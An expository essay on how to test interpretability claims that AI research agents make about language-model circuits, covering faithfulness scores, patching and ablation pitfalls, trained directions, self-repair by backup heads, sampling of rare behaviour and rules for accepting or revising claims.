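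To test their explanation, the researchers selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits that stayed misranked on new prompts. They restored some of the full model's signals to both circuits and checked whether the better one then scored higher on faithfulness. They tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair. In 96 pairs, a set that corrected the ranking on one group of prompts also corrected it on a held-out group. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the signals was enough to correct the ranking, and these were typically the inputs to a single component.

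The 60 small repairs are better evidence than the large ones, because restoring 80% of the signals gives both circuits much of the information they were supposed to compute. Anyone who copies the method should also run the search on correctly ranked pairs, since 50 attempts might reverse some of those rankings too. The behaviour score isn't a neutral measure either, because it relies on resampling, which also distorts the context.

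Changing the measure doesn't solve the problem. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, the KL divergence, the logit difference and the difference in probability all ranked the worse circuit higher. Scoring the circuit under several kinds of ablation and checking its answers as well as its probabilities should help more. If a circuit passes under zero ablation but fails with resampled activations, the tester should find out why before accepting it.

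### Two mechanisms can pass as one

A circuit may score well because it contains two mechanisms that have little to do with each other. Rai and colleagues ran a discovery algorithm on Llama-3.1-8B with a set of prompts that was half addition and half entity binding (naming the object in a given box). They compared the result with circuits found on each task alone, using held-out prompts:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
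|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half and half | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits found on one task fail on the other, so the tasks seem to rely on different mechanisms. But the circuit found on mixed prompts does at least as well on each task as the circuit specialised for that task. An agent that had seen only the mixed prompts could claim to have found a general mechanism for looking up and combining items, and the faithfulness scores would support that claim.

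Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both specialised circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The discovery algorithm produces this combination because it scores each edge on every prompt, averages the scores and keeps the top 5% of edges. An edge that matters only for addition keeps about half of its score in the average, which can still be enough to put it in the top 5%.

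Here the researchers knew they had mixed two tasks. An agent studying a single task may not know that the model handles some of the task's prompts differently, as Qwen seems to do with questions about the first and the eighth box. Rai and colleagues recommend grouping the prompts before looking for a circuit. They represent each prompt by its edge scores, cluster the prompts with similar scores and find a circuit for each cluster, without using task labels. They treat the clusters only as hypotheses about where the mechanisms differ.

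The tester can also use an intervention that would have different effects on one mechanism than on two. If the mixed circuit were one mechanism, ablating the edges that occur only in the addition circuit should damage entity binding too. If entity binding survives, the claim fails. Bayat Makou and colleagues showed that this kind of test can work by using it to separate two rules that they had trained into tiny transformers.

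### The intervention can miss what never varies

Activation patching detects only components whose activations differ between the two prompts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained models on Python code with most weights forced to zero, so that few connections remained to trace.

In one task, a program creates a variable as either a set or a string. When the variable's name appears later, the model has to continue with ".add" for a set or "+=" for a string. Gao and colleagues studied a version in which the variable is always called "current" and believe the model solves it in two steps. One attention head copies the name "current" onto the token that creates the set or string. At the later mention of "current", another head finds the token marked with that name and copies the variable's type to the end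 of the text.

In the main version of the task, the two programs in a pair share the same name and differ only in the type, though the name changes from pair to pair. If the tester patches an activation that carries only the name, the new value is identical to the old one, so the output doesn't change and the component scores zero. A claim that leaves out names would therefore pass on every pair, including new pairs with names the agent had never seen. Gao and colleagues found in early experiments that patching made good scores much easier to get, but that the resulting circuits were unsatisfying.

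They switched to mean ablation, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average over the models' training text. An average over thousands of programs contains neither the name nor the type, so a circuit that omits the components that carry the name has no access to it. They also checked that ablating the circuit itself ruined the model's performance. They still regard this as weaker than causal scrubbing, and their circuits did not fully meet that standard.

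The reference set for the average matters as much as the choice of method. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences from the same template. That was reasonable for a claim about which name the model chooses, but the averages still carry the information that a name comes next. If an agent claims to explain the whole prediction, the tester needs pairs that also vary the other parts of the prediction, such as a sentence that ends in a name and one that ends in a place. For the Python task, the tester could patch between programs with different variable names and check whether the model still finds the right variable.

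### The intervention can be too strong

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* (2026) is part of a series of posts that tries to identify the right circuit in a toy network whose neurons use tanh, a function that levels off at 1 for large inputs. In one experiment in the series, the researchers pushed activations shared by the full network and a candidate circuit far outside their normal range, then checked whether the output changed in the same way in both. Most candidates passed, probably because of the levelling off. Inputs of 0.5 and 1 give 0.46 and 0.76, while 3 and 10 both give 1.00 to two decimal places. Two circuits that calculate quite different values will therefore look the same after an extreme intervention. Activations within the normal range separated the two leading candidates, but only slightly.

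Patching whole circuits had a similar problem. When the researchers patched the candidate circuits between two inputs, several got perfect scores for both sufficiency and necessity. Patching everything outside the circuits gave a clearer answer, and one candidate scored highest on both remaining measures. But the researchers calculated the scores on only four inputs, and versions of that candidate with different edges still tied.

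As with a pass bar, the tester can check an intervention in advance by trying it on several circuits known to be wrong. If most of them pass, the intervention doesn't distinguish wrong circuits from correct ones well enough.

### Several explanations can pass every test

The ties in the toy network are not unusual. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit networks small enough to search nearly exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways, such as "at least one input is 1, but not both" or "the first is 1 and the second is not, or the reverse".

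The researchers looked for explanations in two ways:

- Find a circuit, then interpret it. They found 85 subsets of the network that computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. Each subset had, on average, 536 ways of assigning logical operations to its neurons that agreed with the neurons' activations.
- Choose an algorithm, then find where the network carries it out. They took two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

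All 159 placements would pass a test that used only interchange interventions. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one valid placement.

These figures probably overstate the difficulty for language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so there is almost nothing to hold out. Sentences can vary in many more ways, which gives a wrong explanation more chances to fail. This fits the finding that networks trained on several logical operations at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four operations. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

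Méloux and colleagues point out that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the model. Choosing between two explanations makes no practical difference if they predict the same result for every intervention that anyone will run. But if they predict different results for an untried intervention, at least one is wrong in a way the test did not detect, and passing the test does not favour either. The tester can rule out more explanations by asking for a prediction that would be surprising unless the claim were true.

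Gao and colleagues studied a model that closes lists in Python, where a nested list must end in two brackets and a flat list in one. They concluded that the model marks each opening bracket and then averages the marks over the text so far. If so, a long nested list should lower the average enough that the model closes it with only one bracket. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An explanation in which the model keeps an exact count of the brackets would fit short lists equally well but would not predict the mistake.

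### A flexible map can fit any network

The map that interchange interventions rely on is simple when a head's whole output represents a variable of the algorithm. Otherwise, researchers often train a map that converts an activation vector into new coordinates, a few of which represent the variable. The experimenter replaces those coordinates with their values from another prompt, then converts the vector back to its original coordinates.

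Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input. It doesn't show that anyone could find such a map, so the researchers also trained some. Their algorithm for IOI has one internal variable, which records whether the first or the second person mentioned is the giver. They looked for this variable in Pythia models of several sizes, using neural networks of up to eight layers as maps.

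The maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even on models with random weights. Those models had learned nothing, so the maps must have supplied the algorithm. A map this powerful can compute the order of the names from the activations and then write in whatever values make the random model output the right name. A claim based on such a map would pass a test on new sentences even though it describes only the map.

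Sutter and colleagues first scored the maps on separate test sentences with names that also occurred in training. When they used different names for training and testing, accuracy was low. The maps had learned how to handle particular names rather than a general rule, which the first test could not detect because it reused those names.

Another good control is to run the method that produced a claim on a copy of the model with random weights. If it does equally well there, its score is no evidence about the trained model. Restricting the map to linear functions also helps. As one of the Pythia models learned the task, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance. But Sutter and colleagues could give no formal reason to prefer linear maps, and some models do seem to encode information nonlinearly.

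### A direction can create the effect it seems to reveal

Even a linear map with a single direction can mislead. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method that trains a direction until patching along it gives the desired answer. Patching along a direction d of length 1 changes only the part of the activation that lies along d:

patched = b + ((a − b) · d)d

Here b is the activation in the run the experimenter is changing, and a is the activation from the other prompt. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how such a patch can change the output in the expected way even though the model does not use d. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. One, the disconnected coordinate, differs between the two prompts but has no effect on later layers. The other, the dormant coordinate, is the same on both prompts but would affect later layers if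 it changed. Let d = (1, 1)/√2, which points halfway between them.

| Activation | Disconnected coordinate | Dormant coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Other prompt (a) | 4 | 0 |
| Original prompt (b) | 0 | 0 |
| b after patching along d | 2 | 2 |
| b after patching the whole activation | 4 | 0 |

Patching along d raises the dormant coordinate to 2, a value it has on neither prompt. This switches on a pathway that neither prompt activates, so the output changes even though the difference used in the patch doesn't otherwise affect the output. An experimenter would wrongly conclude that d carries the variable.

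Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in GPT-2 small, in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the IOI circuit. Patching along it still seemed to transfer information about the position of the names. They also used DAS to find a direction in the residual stream that carried the same information and held up under further experiments, so the method can give correct results.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in a 2024 reply. One of their arguments, as Méloux and colleagues summarise it, is that a direction found by DAS still lets people predict and manipulate the model's behaviour. The most recent study, *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), focuses on how DAS learns rather than on dormant pathways. As a check, they patch the whole activation at the same place, which involves no training and so transfers only what the model computes there.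 In the table, that patch leaves the dormant coordinate at 0 and has no effect.

They compared the two kinds of patch at 18,221 places in six small models. Patching along the trained direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of them, or 90%. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B had to finish a short film review with a word such as "great" or "terrible". Patching the whole activation at the verb in layer 10 moved the answer 9% as far as replacing the entire review did, while patching along the trained direction moved it 86% as far.

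The trained directions had these effects on test pairs, so held-out prompts would not have exposed the problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of it to the usual training objective, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole activation, its effect ended up close to that value. Freezing the models' attention weights also removed 58% of the excess. This suggests many of the directions work by making a later attention head attend to a position it would normally give little weight.

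A part can have a larger effect than the whole because the remaining part may have the opposite effect. In the table, patching along (1, −1)/√2 would lower the dormant coordinate to −2, and the two patches together would leave it at 0. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole.

Whenever a claim concerns a direction, the tester should therefore also patch the whole activation, which takes only a few extra runs per pair. If that has no effect, the direction may still be useful for controlling the model, but the test gives little reason to think that the model uses it there on ordinary prompts. The agent should state in the frozen claim whether it means that the direction can control the model or that the model uses it on ordinary prompts.

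### Rare behaviour can escape the sample

A claim can also hold on nearly every input and be wrong about a few. Suppose that the model switches to a different mechanism when a particular phrase occurs, and that one prompt in 10,000 contains it. The probability that 738 random prompts, enough for a margin of ±0.05, include the phrase at least once is

1 − 0.9999^738 = 0.07

so the tester has a 93% chance of never seeing the other mechanism. Even if the phrase came up once and the circuit scored 0 on that prompt, the average would fall by only 0.0014. A claim that needed an average of 0.90 would still pass easily. A tester who wants to catch such failures has to examine the worst individual results as well as the average.

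If one random prompt in 10,000 contains the phrase, a tester needs about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which is practical for a small model. If one in a billion contains it, the tester needs about three billion. If the tester generates prompts from templates that can't produce the phrase, no number of prompts will be enough.

The tester can instead search for failures, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did, but a search finds only failures on the prompts it covers. The tester can also change the supposedly irrelevant components directly, without searching prompts, hoping to activate a hidden pathway. In the toy network, changes within the normal range had little effect, but extreme ones broke every candidate circuit, including the best. An extreme change therefore shows that a pathway exists, but not that any input would activate it. A tester who rejected claims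 on this basis might reject all of them.

The agent can at least limit its claim to what the sample supports. If none of the 738 random tests fails, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate on that kind of prompt is below 0.41%. This supports "the circuit accounts for at least 199 in 200 prompts of this kind" but not "the model always does this".

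## Can a correct claim fail, and should passing be required?

A harder test rejects more wrong claims, but it may also reject correct ones. An agent can correctly name the heads that copy "Mary" to the output and still mispredict what happens when a tester ablates them, because the rest of the model may behave differently after the ablation.

### Other components can make up the loss

GPT-2 small behaves this way on IOI. On the prompts used in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026), the correct name led the other by 2.57 logits. Ablating all three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) changed the lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads took over. An agent that had claimed "these three heads supply the name" and predicted that ablating them would remove at least half the lead would have failed the test. Ablating the backups and name movers together had 1.9 times the effect of their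 separate ablations added together.

Researchers call this self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied it in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual statements for the model to complete, such as the sport a named athlete plays. They took two measurements for each layer:

- the direct effect, which is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer
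- the total effect, which is how much that logit changes when they replace the layer's output and let the later layers respond.

When a layer in the middle of the network was ablated, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. A later attention layer raised the answer's logit more than before, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. Wang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2's backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network, but this network, Chinchilla, was trained without dropout.

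Suppose an agent calculates from a head's output that the head adds 2.0 logits to Mary's lead, and the tester accepts any reduction from 1 to 3 logits when the head is ablated. If later layers restore 70% of the loss, ablation lowers the lead by only 0.6, and a correct claim about the head fails. An agent that had measured the effect by ablation would have made a better prediction, because its estimate would already include this compensation.

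Self-repair may be regular enough to predict. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four models as they judged statements true or false. One or two neurons in each model carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed these core neurons in steps and measured how much other components contributed to the verdict at each step. The results fitted a straight line:

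contribution = own + γλ

The dose λ is 1 when the core neurons have their normal activation, 0 when they carry no information about true or false, and −1 when they have their value from the opposite statement. "Own" is the part of a component's contribution that doesn't depend on the core neurons, and γ is how strongly the component responds to them. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Of 81 components downstream of the core neurons, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. These proportions don't describe components in general, because the researchers had picked components whose outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. On IOI, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the same rule, all with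 a negative γ.

A component can follow this rule and look irrelevant. If own is 2 and γ is −2, it contributes 0 in the normal model and 2 once the core signal is gone. An agent that ablates each head once, in the normal model, would dismiss it. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component if a method looks only at one component at a time in the unaltered model. Their own method ablates each candidate twice, once normally and once with the name movers already ablated:

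growth = effect with the name movers ablated − effect in the normal model

Ranking heads by growth put a documented backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the unaltered model. Ablating other sets of three heads that did similar damage, instead of the name movers, lowered the figure to 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are ablated and not just on how much damage the ablation does.

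A tester can allow for self-repair by ablating the backups together with the main heads, or by holding the backups at their normal outputs so that they can't respond. Gong and colleagues held the backups fixed after ablating the name movers, and the lead fell sharply. But the agent has to name the backups in its frozen claim. If it can name them after an ablation has had no effect, no ablation can refute the claim.

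### One site among many, or the wrong dose

Several components may also write the same information all the time. In the study of sign errors, Agarwal and colleagues removed the sign direction from one late layer at a time, which had almost no effect except at Llama's last layers. Removing it from five layers at once lowered Llama's lead in integration by parts by 7.09 logits. Phi-4, which spreads the sign over about fifteen layers, hardly responded to steering at two of them. A steering test at those two layers would therefore reject the correct claim that late layers write Phi-4's signs.

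Agarwal and colleagues conclude that an edit jointly tests the location and the network's "cooperation". They suggest that layers that always push towards minus can be steered, while layers that amplify whichever sign the model has already computed resist steering. Their results don't fit this well, because Llama's layer 79 was the clearest amplifier they found, yet Llama had the highest flip rate of any model in integration by parts. So an agent can't yet rely on this distinction to predict which steering tests will fail.

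A correct claim about a feature can also fail an ablation test. In a preliminary check for *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a model's assistant persona, ablating one feature rarely changed the behaviour the researchers knew it was tied to. One reason they give is that related features may carry the same information. They steered in both directions instead. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) steers across a block of five neighbouring layers because no single layer held most of the effect.

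The next layer may also undo part of an edit. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream in seven model families. In five, each layer tended to write a vector that partly opposed the previous layer's, and the opposition grew with the strength of the previous layer's output. They suggest this is one reason steering often takes extreme doses. It probably doesn't explain Phi-4's resistance, since GPT-2 and the Phi models were the two families without the pattern.

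An ablation also has a dose, which the tester usually hasn't chosen. Ahmad and colleagues calculate it for a neuron whose activation is a on the current prompt and a′ on the opposite one. If the tester sets the neuron to v, the dose is

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

where m is the midpoint between a and a′. Take an invented neuron that has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart, so m is 4. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, which is further from normal than the value for the false statement. Replacing it with an average of 5 over some dataset gives 0.5, which leaves half the signal in place. Suppose the agent correctly says that the neuron carries the verdict and predicts the effect of removing its signal. Zero ablation could then have too large an effect, and mean ablation too small a one. The tester can avoid both by setting the neuron to 4, where the dose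 is 0, or by copying in the value 2 from the opposite statement, where it is −1.

Steering doses have no such natural unit when the direction doesn't come from a pair of prompts. A tester may reject a correct claim by trying only one small α, or accept a wrong one by trying twenty values and keeping the best result. The frozen claim should therefore state the doses as well as the direction.

### Tests outside the claim's scope

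A failure outside a claim's stated scope doesn't refute the claim, but the boundary can be hard to see. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a feature for refusing requests, found on chat-format text, failed to carry over to ordinary web text. A claim about "the refusal feature" therefore fails on web text, though it might pass if limited to chats. Agents often omit such qualifications because everything they looked at had the same format.

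A circuit claim's scope also includes the method used to find it. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied seven choices in the search for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, taking every option from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a claim. Pairs of these combinations disagreed about the claim 73.2% of the time, and the most common claim came from only 41.1% of them. The study varied how circuits are found, not how they are tested, but a tester who used different settings from the agent's and treated any disagreement as a failure would reject most claims whether or not they were right. The tester should use the settings specified in the claim and report results under other settings separately.

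### What the errors cost

The figures in this calculation are invented. Suppose agents submit 1,000 claims, of which 300 are right. A test passes 90% of right claims and 10% of wrong ones. It accepts 270 right claims and 70 wrong ones, so 270 out of 340, or 79%, of the accepted claims are right. In general,

share right = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of submitted claims that are right, s is the probability that a right claim passes, and f is the probability that a wrong one passes.

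| Test | Claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that are right | Right claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 1,000 | 30% | 0 |
| Passes 90% of right and 10% of wrong claims | 340 | 79% | 30 |
| Passes 90% of right and 25% of wrong claims | 445 | 61% | 30 |
| Passes 50% of right and 10% of wrong claims | 220 | 68% | 150 |
| Two independent tests, each 90% and 10%, both required | 250 | 97% | 57 |

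Letting more wrong claims through reduces the share from 79% to 61%. Self-repair or a bad dose would look more like the fourth row, where accepted claims are less reliable and the test rejects half of the correct ones.

The share of accepted claims that are right also depends on how often the agent is right. Suppose a test accepts 90% of right claims and 10% of wrong ones. If only 10% of an agent's claims are right, the test accepts as many wrong claims as right ones. If 75% are right, about 96% of the accepted claims are right. A tester can estimate these two rates using claims already known to be right or wrong, but nobody knows whether the estimates hold for large models trained in the ordinary way, where self-repair may be more common.

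### The arguments over requiring a test

Khan and colleagues write that "plausible explanations should not be accepted without successful causal validation". They apply this even when the first hypothesis describes the task correctly. Their requirement is weaker than a held-out test because the agent in their system both designs and judges the validation.

Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In their example, a model translates into Spanish, where "the doctor" has to be masculine or feminine. A neuron causes the model to choose the masculine form, and every doctor in the data is a man. As with claims A and B about the name movers, the data can't show whether the neuron responds to doctors or to men. Someone who picked the wrong explanation would report that the model infers gender from profession when the neuron only responds to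 the person being male. Lee and colleagues say that many current causal interpretations don't meet their standard, because interventions affect several behaviours at once, work on some inputs but not on similar ones, or have effects that fit more than one explanation.

A test can meet all these demands and still use a score that favours the worse circuit, so Geng and colleagues want researchers to rethink how they evaluate circuits as well as how they find them. No kind of ablation was safest on every task. When they compared published circuits with edited ones, mean ablation gave misleading scores more often than zero ablation on the IOI task, while zero ablation did so more often on the greater-than task. This is a reason to check the test on known circuits before using it to reject claims, not to accept claims without a test.

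The case for accepting untested findings is that the field is young. Olah and Jermyn point out in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* that early sciences are often qualitative. The discovery of cells took decades to lead to quantitative tools such as counting white blood cells in cancer research. Spectral lines, the particular colours of light that elements emit or absorb, became quantitative only when Bohr connected them to electron orbits. An agent that notices a strange attention pattern may likewise know too little to predict the size of an ablation effect, and a rule that discarded the observation would lose something valuable. But even qualitative findings about cells could be checked by other people with their own microscopes. Before an agent's description of a head is accepted, somebody else should at least see the same pattern on new prompts.

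Karvonen and colleagues discuss the related argument that interpretability tools are good for generating hypotheses because people can't fully trust their output. They accept that this is useful for tasks such as flagging unusual transcripts in a large collection. They also asked language models to guess the causes of four behaviours from a description alone, without access to the model's internals. This is a sensible baseline for exploratory work too, because a hypothesis that a language model could have guessed isn't evidence that the tool found anything.

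Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, think free exploration was right for a new field, but that researchers now have enough experience to begin setting standards. They would use the standards as "guides, not doctrines" and as one part of judging a study, because passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Their approach leaves room for exploratory findings if people label them correctly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends treating the first description of a component as a hypothesis and checking whether it makes good predictions about the network. Researchers can publish a circuit hypothesis that hasn't passed a held-out test, but they might need a pass before calling the circuit established.

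### Swapping heads that should be alike

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no expert labels and no one to turn English into predictions. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's behaviour. They swap two parts of each pair of heads separately. The KQ weights determine which tokens a head attends to, and the OV weights determine what it writes after attending to them. The distance between heads 1 and 2 is

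distance = ½ (change after swapping KQ + change after swapping OV)

Each change is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the swap, averaged over 40 prompts. It is 0 when the probabilities are identical.

The agent has already sorted the heads into clusters by role. Each head's silhouette score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other heads in its cluster and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other cluster. The score is close to 1 when the head is much more like its own cluster than any other, and negative when it is more like another. Haklay and colleagues averaged the scores over all heads.

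| Task | Random clusters | Expert clusters | Agent, average | One-pass system, average | Correlation with agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.74 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

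The last column gives Kendall's τ between a clustering's silhouette score and how closely it matched the experts' clustering. A τ of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was positive and statistically significant in four tasks but absent for IOI in Pythia-160M, where the agent's experiments also cast doubt on a published label.

The results are good enough to help choose between several runs of an agent, as Haklay and colleagues suggest, but too weak to support a pass mark. The experts' clusters scored only 0.02 on coloured objects, no better than the system that wrote its explanations in one pass. On acronyms, the best single run of either system scored 0.30, compared with the experts' 0.16, and we can't tell from the test whether that run was better or scored higher by chance.

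Like a faithfulness score, the silhouette score doesn't depend on the roles the agent assigns. Self-repair could also make two heads look alike, if the model compensates for swapping either one. And an agent that remembered the published IOI clusters would do well without running any experiments. Haklay and colleagues describe the method as a proof of concept that doesn't solve every problem they found.

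A swap could still be useful as one held-out intervention among others. If an agent claims that heads 9.9 and 10.0 do the same job, the tester can swap their weights, run the model on new sentences, and compare the effect with that of swapping heads the agent put in different clusters.

### Three acceptance rules

The strictest rule accepts every claim that passes and rejects every claim that fails. It is easy to apply, and people can't argue for an exception when they dislike a result. But if 300 of 1,000 claims are right, and the test passes 90% of right claims and 10% of wrong ones, the rule accepts 70 wrong claims and discards 30 right ones. It also treats a pass as if it settled the explanation. *Position* (2026) objects that "validation is not identification" and argues that researchers must disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. It recommends that they list the assumptions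 that rule out other explanations, test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if an important one failed.

If passing is necessary but not sufficient, a claim must also meet other requirements, such as beating a named rival explanation. In the table's last row, a second test with the same error rates leaves only 7 wrong claims among the 250 accepted, but it doubles the testing and rejects 57 right claims instead of 30. The benefit depends on the two tests making different mistakes, so a second batch of similar sentences would add little.

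The third option is to treat the result as one piece of evidence. A pass multiplies the odds that the claim is right by s/f, and a failure multiplies them by (1 − s)/(1 − f). If the test passes 90% of right claims and 10% of wrong ones, a failure lowers the probability from 30% to 4.5%. If it passes only half of the right claims and still 10% of the wrong ones, a failure lowers the probability only to 19%. Unlike the other two rules, this one lets a tester who suspects self-repair take it into account. But the calculation requires estimates of s and f, and someone who likes the claim can choose estimates that keep it looking probable. The tester should therefore fix the estimates and the pass mark before the test.

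Which rule makes sense depends on what people will do with the claim. Suppose acting on a right claim gains G and acting on a wrong one loses L. Acting is worthwhile when the probability that the claim is right exceeds

L / (L + G)

If a wrong claim wastes one day of a researcher's time and a right one saves ten, the claim is worth following up when its chance of being right is above 9%, so even an untested claim with a 30% chance qualifies. If someone plans to remove a component from a deployed model because a circuit claim says it is harmless, the loss might be nine times the gain. The threshold is then 90%, and a single pass that leaves the claim with a 79% chance of being right isn't enough. It is reasonable to require a pass and further evidence before removing the component, but the same requirement would waste the researcher's time.

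### After a failure

A prediction may fail because the test is faulty, so the tester should check the apparatus before judging the claim. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examined whether an answer readable from a model's activations partway through its reasoning controls the model's final answer. In the steering experiment, a check on the apparatus failed. The plan had already labelled that outcome uninterpretable, so the study drew no conclusion either way. The researchers then ran one exploratory experiment, having decided beforehand to stop working on the causal question whatever it showed. Without such a limit, a tester could keep blaming the apparatus until a favourable result appeared.

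If the apparatus worked, the claim as written has failed. McCann argues that setting bars in advance prevents researchers from quietly replacing a failed claim with a weaker one. The failures in that project were also useful. One revealed that, late in training, a fast method for estimating patching effects ranked components in nearly the opposite order from the measured effects. Khan and colleagues likewise want failed and incomplete experiments to stay visible to the people reviewing an agent's work.

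Discarding a claim that fails the test takes the least work, but it loses whatever was right in the claim. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network, and a third study that later showed both were partly correct. A rule that rejected the first two outright would have thrown away two useful starting points.

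An agent whose claim fails a test can narrow it to the part that passed. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats a successful patch as evidence of sufficiency only. If an agent also claims necessity and that test fails because backup components take over, it can keep only the sufficiency claim. It can also limit the claim to certain sentences. But an agent that keeps narrowing its claim will end up describing only the prompts it has already seen, and each narrower claim needs fresh tests like any other revision.

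Sometimes the failure suggests a different mechanism. If ablating the name movers has little effect, the agent may propose that other heads take over, name them, and predict what happens when the tester ablates both groups. That is a new claim, so the stricter standard for repeated attempts applies. For the IOI heads, another round of testing would be worthwhile because backup heads explain both the small effect of ablating the name movers alone and the large effect of ablating both groups.
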